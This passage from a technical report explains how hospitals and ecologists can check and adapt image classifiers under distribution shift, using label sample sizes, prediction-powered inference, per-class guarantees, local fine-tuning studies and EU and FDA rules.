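2. For each target image, average the class probabilities from all the nominated snapshots. The most probable class becomes the reference answer.
3. Score every snapshot by how often it agrees with the reference answers, giving all classes equal weight.
4. Use the snapshot with the highest score.

Nominating models within each method prevents a criterion from selecting only models trained on a similar objective. On five transfers between brain-scan collections and two between chest X-ray collections, this procedure averaged 84.5% accuracy. The best single criterion, a rescaled version of DEV, averaged 81.5%, and choosing with target labels gave 90.8%. When the nominees came from one pool of all methods, the average fell to 81.7%.

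This is progress, but two-thirds of the gap remains. The main comparison doesn't include an unadapted model, so it doesn't show whether adapting with this procedure beats leaving the model alone. The procedure still relies on agreement, so if most candidates share an error, it penalises the few that avoid it.

A developer with several labelled sites should therefore choose the settings on held-out sites and fix them before seeing the target. For test-time methods, the trial should last as long as the intended use. Choosing a method whose results vary little between settings also helps. So does scoring candidates on target images that weren't used for adaptation, which improved all the leading criteria in Ericsson and colleagues' tests. If different criteria lead to models whose predictions differ for many patients, the hospital has good reason to keep the original model until it has some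 labels.

### Different labelling rules

Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of 1,000 lymph-node slides. In each, 150 slides contain a clear metastasis and 50 contain only a few isolated tumour cells. The first hospital counts isolated cells as positive, and the second counts them as negative. A model that flags all 200 slides is 100% accurate at the first hospital. At the second it is 95% accurate, and a quarter of the slides it flags are false positives.

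No check that uses only unlabelled data from these hospitals can tell them apart, because the images, the models and the source labels are the same for both. Adapting a model to that data also produces the same result for both, apart from random variation in training.

If a new hospital labels cases by a different rule from the source hospitals, pseudo-labels can make the difference harder to remove. They follow the source hospitals' rule, so training on them makes the model more confident about the cases on which the hospitals disagree.

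Two hospitals can use the same name for a disease but different rules for deciding which patients have it. Lee and colleagues describe how experts establish true disease status by reading patients' records, which is expensive at scale. If one hospital pays for this review and another relies on billing codes, their labels can disagree for the same patient.

A deployer can ask about a hospital's written criteria and also check its past rate of positive diagnoses. If pathologists at the second hospital recorded 15% of similar slides as positive and the model flags 20%, the pathologists may be using a stricter rule, or the model may be producing ordinary false alarms.

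The most direct check is for staff from both hospitals to label the same cases, including borderline ones. If the source labels record isolated cells separately, the developer can relabel the source data under the new hospital's rule and retrain. If they record only "positive" or "negative", someone has to look at the slides again. Comparing only the written criteria takes less work, but two departments can apply the same criteria differently.

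### Warning signs and responses

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The classes are equally common at both sites | Local records show a different prevalence, or the flagged share moves towards the source prevalence during adaptation | Balance the source data and pseudo-labels, then correct the classifier, trying several plausible prevalences |
| The target has no new classes | Groups of images lie far from all source images, or local lists include unknown species or diseases | Inspect each group before adapting, and send unfamiliar cases to an expert |
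| The unlabelled data represent the site | The collection and the site's register differ in dates, departments or numbers | Collect consecutive cases from the target, and measure its difference from the source separately |
| Cases arrive in a mixed order | The adapted model gives long runs of one answer and the original doesn't | Mix cases within batches, reset the model regularly, or keep the source statistics |
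| Augmentation keeps the answer the same | Recomputed labels change, or an expert answers differently for altered images | Use a narrower alteration, or change the answer along with the image |
| The chosen settings suit the target | Different criteria pick models that disagree about many cases | Fix the settings on held-out sites, and keep the original model if the choice remains unclear |
| Both sites use the same labelling rules | None in unlabelled data; written criteria or past diagnosis rates may differ | Have staff from both sites label the same cases, then relabel the source data if necessary |

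## Using a small labelled sample from the site

If the fourth hospital draws a few hundred patches at random from its routine work and a pathologist labels them, the share that the model gets right estimates its accuracy there. This holds under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them, because the labels follow the hospital's own rules. Unlabelled slides alone, however many there are, can't provide an estimate that holds under all these shifts.

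### How many labels a measurement takes

Suppose the model's true accuracy is p. In a random sample of n patches, the observed accuracy will be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. To keep the error within a margin d, the hospital therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an accuracy near 80% with a margin of 5 points takes 246 labels. Estimating sensitivity takes more because only patches with tumour count towards it. If sensitivity is near 90%, the same margin requires 139 tumour patches, and at a prevalence of 10% the pathologist has to label about 1,390 random patches to find them.

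| Margin | Labels for an accuracy near 80% | Positives for a sensitivity near 90% | Random cases at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 35 | 350 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 139 | 1,390 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 385 | 3,850 |

The last column gives averages. Half the time, 1,390 patches will contain fewer than 139 tumours, so the pathologist would need about 1,590 patches to be 95% sure of finding at least 139. The formula is also only rough for the smallest samples, where an exact binomial interval is better.

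Checking only the patches that the model flags would save labels, but it would leave out every tumour the model missed. The most efficient mix of flagged and unflagged patches would still require about 1,160 labels for a model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

A labelled sample of 246 would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 72% from one of 83%, which was not possible with unlabelled data. With a cut-off halfway between them, the hospital would pick the wrong one about 3% of the time if the true accuracy were 72%, and 1% if it were 83%. If those two explanations are the only candidates, a much smaller sample would do. One implies that a quarter of the flagged patches contain tumour, and the other that three-quarters do. Among 20 random flagged patches, the pathologist would expect to find tumour in either 5 or 15, and the chance of a result on the wrong side of 10 is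 about 1%. A count near 10 would suggest that neither explanation is right.

All these figures assume independent cases. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, so if the model gets one wrong, it will probably get others wrong too. If the hospital takes 25 patches from each of about ten slides, and the correlation between errors on the same slide is 0.2, the 246 labels are equivalent to 246 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 42, independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to 12. Taking one or two patches from each of many slides avoids most of this loss.

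### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The hospital can often get a more precise estimate from the same labels by also using the model's predictions on its unlabelled slides. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general way to do this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average, such as the share of patches with tumour, it computes

average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) on the labelled cases

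The first part is precise because there are so many unlabelled cases, but it contains all the model's errors. The second part measures those errors and removes them. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the model is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population.

For example, suppose the model flags 30.5% of 100,000 patches as tumour. A pathologist labels 200 other patches and finds that the model missed 6 tumours and wrongly flagged 7 normal patches. The estimated prevalence is 30.5% + (6 − 7)/200, or 30%. Its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 from the 200 labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about three times as many labels.

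A poor model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a prevalence of 10%, the differences between label and prediction have more than twice the variance of the labels. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. In this example the best weight is about 0.23, and using the predictions improves precision only as much as collecting about 16% more labels would.

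Accuracy is also an average, so the method can correct the label-free estimates described earlier. The model's confidence replaces the prediction, and whether the model was right replaces the label. Suppose the model's average confidence is 88% over all the hospital's patches and 90% over the labelled sample, where it gets 82% right. The estimated accuracy is then 88 + (82 − 90) = 80%. This corrects for both the model's overconfidence and the labelled patches being slightly easier than usual. How much precision this adds depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it may do so rather poorly at a new hospital.

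*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUROC. The estimate is the measure computed on the labelled cases plus a weighted correction. The correction is the same measure computed with predictions in place of labels on all the cases, minus its value on the labelled cases. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the labelled cases alone. The hospital would have to use probabilities or a second model for the predictions, because the tested model's sensitivity against its own yes-or-no answers is always 100%, which makes the correction zero.

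The labels can also improve the predictions. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, adapt the source model to the target before using it:

1. Divide the labelled target cases into equal groups.
2. For each group, fit a correction to the source model using the labels in all the other groups.
3. Measure the corrected model's errors on the group left out.
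4. Combine the groups, with separate weights for the source model and the correction.

Cross-fitting uses every label both to produce corrections and to test them, but never tests a correction on the labels that produced it. The weights are separate, so the method can leave out a useless correction.

On Camelyon17, the source model's accuracy fell from 96.6% on source data to 78.7% and 67.3% at two held-out hospitals. Its average prediction gave a tumour share of 34%, when the true share was 50%. With 100 labels, the new method's mean squared error was 28% lower than with the labels alone, equivalent to adding about 39 labels. PPI++ without the correction reduced the error by 16%. With larger samples, the new versions reduced it by 42% to 47%, while the original method sometimes did worse than the labels alone. These results are for estimating how common tumour is, so they don't show how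 many labels the method would save in measuring a model's accuracy. On Camelyon17 and the poverty maps, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the truth between 88% and 99% of the time, so they were sometimes too narrow.

### Guarantees for each class

A hospital may want a guarantee for every class, including rare ones. One way to provide this is to have the model return a prediction set, a list of plausible labels for each image. Each label c gets a score for the image, such as one minus the model's probability for c, and enters the set if the score is at most a threshold q_c. A 90% guarantee for each class means that at least 90% of the images that truly belong to a class have that class in their prediction set.

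Listing every class for every image would meet this guarantee but give the doctor no information, so the sets also have to be small. Han and colleagues prove that no rule without target labels can ensure both coverage and small sets under unrestricted shift. For example, the fourth hospital might have pale slides and dark slides, and the model might give dark slides a low probability of tumour. In one scenario, all the tumours are on pale slides, so a strict threshold for tumour is enough. In the other, every dark slide has a tumour, and these make up 30% of all tumours. The images are identical in both scenarios, so a rule that doesn't use local labels returns the same sets. To cover 90% of tumours in the second scenario, it has to list tumour for at least two-thirds of the dark slides. It then lists tumour for the same slides in the first scenario, where none of them has one.

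The proof doesn't rule out label-free guarantees when the hospital knows what kind of shift it has. Under pure label shift, for example, separate thresholds set for each class on the source data remain valid. Source thresholds gave widely varying results in Han and colleagues' tests on real shifts. When a classifier of everyday objects moved from clip art to photographs, a single source threshold covered 98% of images overall but only 19% in the worst class. Separate thresholds raised the worst class to 86%. When a system for recognising human actions moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors, both approaches covered about half the cases overall and almost none in the worst class.

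Their remedy is a labelled audit. The deployer labels m random target cases from each class, sorts the scores of the true labels, and uses one of the highest as the threshold. The audit picks it so that the thresholds for all K classes are valid together with probability at least 1 − δ. If m is too small for this, the threshold is infinite and the class appears in every set. For a coverage of 1 − α, a finite threshold requires

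m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α)

The formula comes from setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample, the most cautious finite choice. That threshold is too low only if all m cases came from the easiest 90% of the class, which has probability 0.9ᵐ. With two classes and an overall confidence of 95%, the audit allows each class a failure probability of 0.05/4, or 1.25%. This requires 42 labels per class, since 0.9⁴¹ is 1.33% and 0.9⁴² is 1.20%. Ten classes need 57 labels each and sixty need 74, so the number per class rises slowly as classes are added.

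These are the minimum numbers of labels that give a finite threshold, and they produce large sets. On the task with 60 actions, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds, which use the same labels without the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, the sets were still 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

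Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the labels come from a random stream. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 42 tumour patches takes about 420 labels on average. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, Han and colleagues drew enough labels to give every class its quota on average, but 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

### What to do with the labels

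The hospital should first use the labels to test the model as it is. If the model performs well enough, the hospital can stop there. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the adjustments that estimate the fewest parameters, because they need fewer labels and are less likely to go wrong.

Resetting the alarm threshold changes one number. To aim for 90% sensitivity, the hospital could set the threshold so that 45 of 50 labelled tumour patches score above it. The true sensitivity would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A threshold taken from another site can miss the target by much more, as happened even between hospitals that had each tuned Epic's sepsis model to their own patients.

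Recalibration usually changes two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If the model gives every patient double the correct odds, setting a = −log 2 (about −0.69) and b = 1 corrects the error. If its predictions are too extreme in both directions, b should be below 1. When the error differs between large groups, as it did for heart-surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, each group needs its own a and enough labels to estimate it. As long as b is positive, neither recalibration nor a new threshold changes how the model ranks patients within a group. If a local sample shows that the ranking is poor, the hospital has to fine-tune the model or replace it.

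Fine-tuning can change millions of model parameters. It also uses up labels, because testing a model on cases it was trained on overstates its performance. With 600 labels, a hospital could keep 246 for a final test and train on the other 354. Cross-fitting makes better use of a small sample, though it tests the fine-tuning procedure rather than the final model.

### Fine-tuning at single cameras

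Fine-tuning a camera-trap model on local labels can easily make it worse. Jeon and colleagues built their benchmark, StreamTrap, from 17 datasets, keeping cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. They divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days and tested each updated model on the next period.

Ordinary fine-tuning made BioCLIP 2 worse at all 20 cameras described earlier, which were chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies. The recipe that raised average accuracy combines two changes.

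The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how much of the network can change. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix W has a million weights, but B and A have only 16,000 in total if their shared dimension is 8.

The second is a loss called balanced softmax, which corrects for common species:

loss = −log( n_y e^(η_y) / Σ n_c e^(η_c) )

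Here η_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is the number of training pictures of that species, y is the correct species, and the sum is over all species. If a camera has 900 training pictures of coyotes and 100 of foxes, the formula gives coyotes a head start of log 9 during training, so the network doesn't need to learn a preference for them. When the network is used, the counts are left out and predictions depend only on the scores. This suits Jeon and colleagues' test, which gives every species equal weight. An ecologist who mainly wants to maximize the share of pictures labelled correctly might prefer to keep some of the head start.

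Each change alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than a point, in a test that used labels from all periods. Together they gave a large gain. The average also hides a clear pattern in the results for the 20 cameras:

| Cameras, by accuracy without local training | Without local training | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA with balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 above 80% | 87.9% | 60.3% | 87.5% |
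| 4 between 73% and 79% | 76.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |
| 8 between 55% and 71% | 63.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% |
| All 20 | 75.8% | 53.2% | 82.2% |

Almost all of the gain came from the eight cameras where the model was weakest. At five of the other twelve, even the better fine-tuning recipe lowered accuracy, by up to 7 points. This is a good reason to measure the model's accuracy at each camera before fine-tuning, since an ecologist who fine-tuned at every camera would use most of the labels where they help little.

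Unlabelled pictures don't reliably show which cameras have low accuracy. Across the 546 cameras, average confidence correlated only moderately with accuracy, and many cameras were far from the trend.

Changes over time explain only part of the difficulty. Even when Jeon and colleagues trained on labels from every period, including the test period, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras. The better recipe beat the original at 474. On the 20 cameras, training on all periods with that recipe reached 90.4%, about 8 points more than training on past periods alone.

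Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models could recover some of those 8 points, because it keeps more of the original's general knowledge. Raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in the recent pictures could also recover some. Both methods helped at some cameras, but Jeon and colleagues chose the settings using future labels, so a real deployment would probably gain less.

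### A regional model for British wildlife

An ecologist with several cameras can pool the labels from all of them and fine-tune one model for the region. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) did this for the United Kingdom, using DeepFaune, an open model for European animals. DeepFaune puts all squirrels in one class, but British law protects the native red squirrel and treats the grey as invasive. The new model has 28 British classes and was trained on 42,719 image crops. As in the StreamTrap recipe, training compensated for rare species and changed only part of the network.

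Fergus tested the fine-tuned model on 20,212 hand-checked pictures from a citizen-science project. It named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, in 88.8% of them. The latest version of DeepFaune scored 56.5% and Google's SpeciesNet 59.0%, mostly because they often gave a broader group instead of the species. When Fergus accepted the broader groups as correct, DeepFaune scored 91.4%, slightly more than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore provided the labels that British users need, without making the model better at recognising animals.

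The model did as well on the test pictures with a random tenth of the training crops, about 150 per class, as with all of them (88.7% and 87.9%, respectively, when broader groups counted). Training took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune, with the same data, raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.6%. The smaller training sets were random samples from the same archive, so their results don't mean that labels from new places are worthless. Fergus recommends collecting further labels from new sites and for species that are easily confused.

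The squirrel results show why a local test is still necessary. On held-out images from the training archive, the model separated red from grey almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99 for both. The citizen-science set had just three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and the model classified all three as grey. Three pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are reason enough for caution about connecting the model to a trap for grey squirrels. Fergus suggests that such a device act only on very confident predictions, and only after a test on local pictures of the protected species.

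The study also shows how related images affect the precision of an estimate. DeepFaune's lead of 2.6 points had a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 when Fergus resampled whole sequences of pictures. Resampling by contributor, which better reflects differences between sites, widened the interval to between −0.2 and 4.6. The test pictures came from a separate project, but 1,039 of the original 21,640 were exact copies of images in the training archive, so Fergus removed every sequence that contained one.

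### Repeating the check

A single local test measures how well the model performs on data from the period when the hospital collected the sample. A new scanner, stain or labelling rule can make the result out of date, so the hospital has to repeat the test.

The number of labels needed depends on how small a change the hospital wants to detect. With two samples of 246 taken a few months apart, each accuracy estimate can be off by 5 points, and the difference between them by 7. The hospital would therefore often miss a real fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, it needs about 1,090 labels in each sample. Prediction-powered inference can reduce this number. Pooling several small samples spreads the labelling over time, but the hospital would detect the fall later.

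If a pathologist takes 30 seconds per patch, labelling 246 patches takes about two hours, labelling 1,090 takes about nine, and labelling the 1,390 needed for sensitivity takes nearly twelve. That is manageable for one model once a year, but a hospital that checked twenty models every quarter would need over 900 hours a year for the sensitivity samples alone.

Routine diagnoses can supply some of the labels without extra labelling work, but a pathologist who has already seen the model's answer may follow it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. And if doctors investigate only the cases the model flags, the cases it misses are never counted. A small random sample that a pathologist labels without seeing the model's output avoids both problems.

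At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, Jeon and colleagues stopped updating the model at different points and tested it on the remaining periods. Stopping after a quarter of the periods gave 73.1%, less than the 76.2% without any local training. Stopping after half gave 77.8%, and after three-quarters 82.7%. Each stopping point left different periods for testing, so part of the rise may reflect the seasons tested. They also tried to predict from unlabelled pictures whether the next update would help, but rules based on confidence and on image features did about as well as a coin toss.

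### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must reflect the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A developer who trained a tumour classifier only on Dutch slides and sold it across Europe would have to consider whether those slides represent the ones from other laboratories. The article doesn't set a sample size or require a test at each hospital.

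The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are now in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they delay the high-risk rules. The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's trade body. The 2024 Act put medical devices that need outside certification in the second group. According to the preamble, the Commission should be able to limit individual requirements where a product's own safety law gives equal protection, so the requirement could be narrower by the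 time it reaches hospitals.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft as warning that performance may change or degrade in use, and as saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finalize it. The same report quotes an FDA official as saying that developers should validate algorithms in the population they are meant for. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

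The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of these devices after deployment. Its questions cover which measures to use, over what period, and the role of expert review, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Expert review would include the kind of labelled sample described here.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes final FDA guidance from August 2025 that lets a manufacturer agree with the agency in advance on a plan for updating a model. The manufacturer specifies the updates it expects to make and how it will validate them. It can then make those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. A hospital that wants a supplier to fine-tune a model on local slides should ask whether the supplier's plan covers that kind of update.
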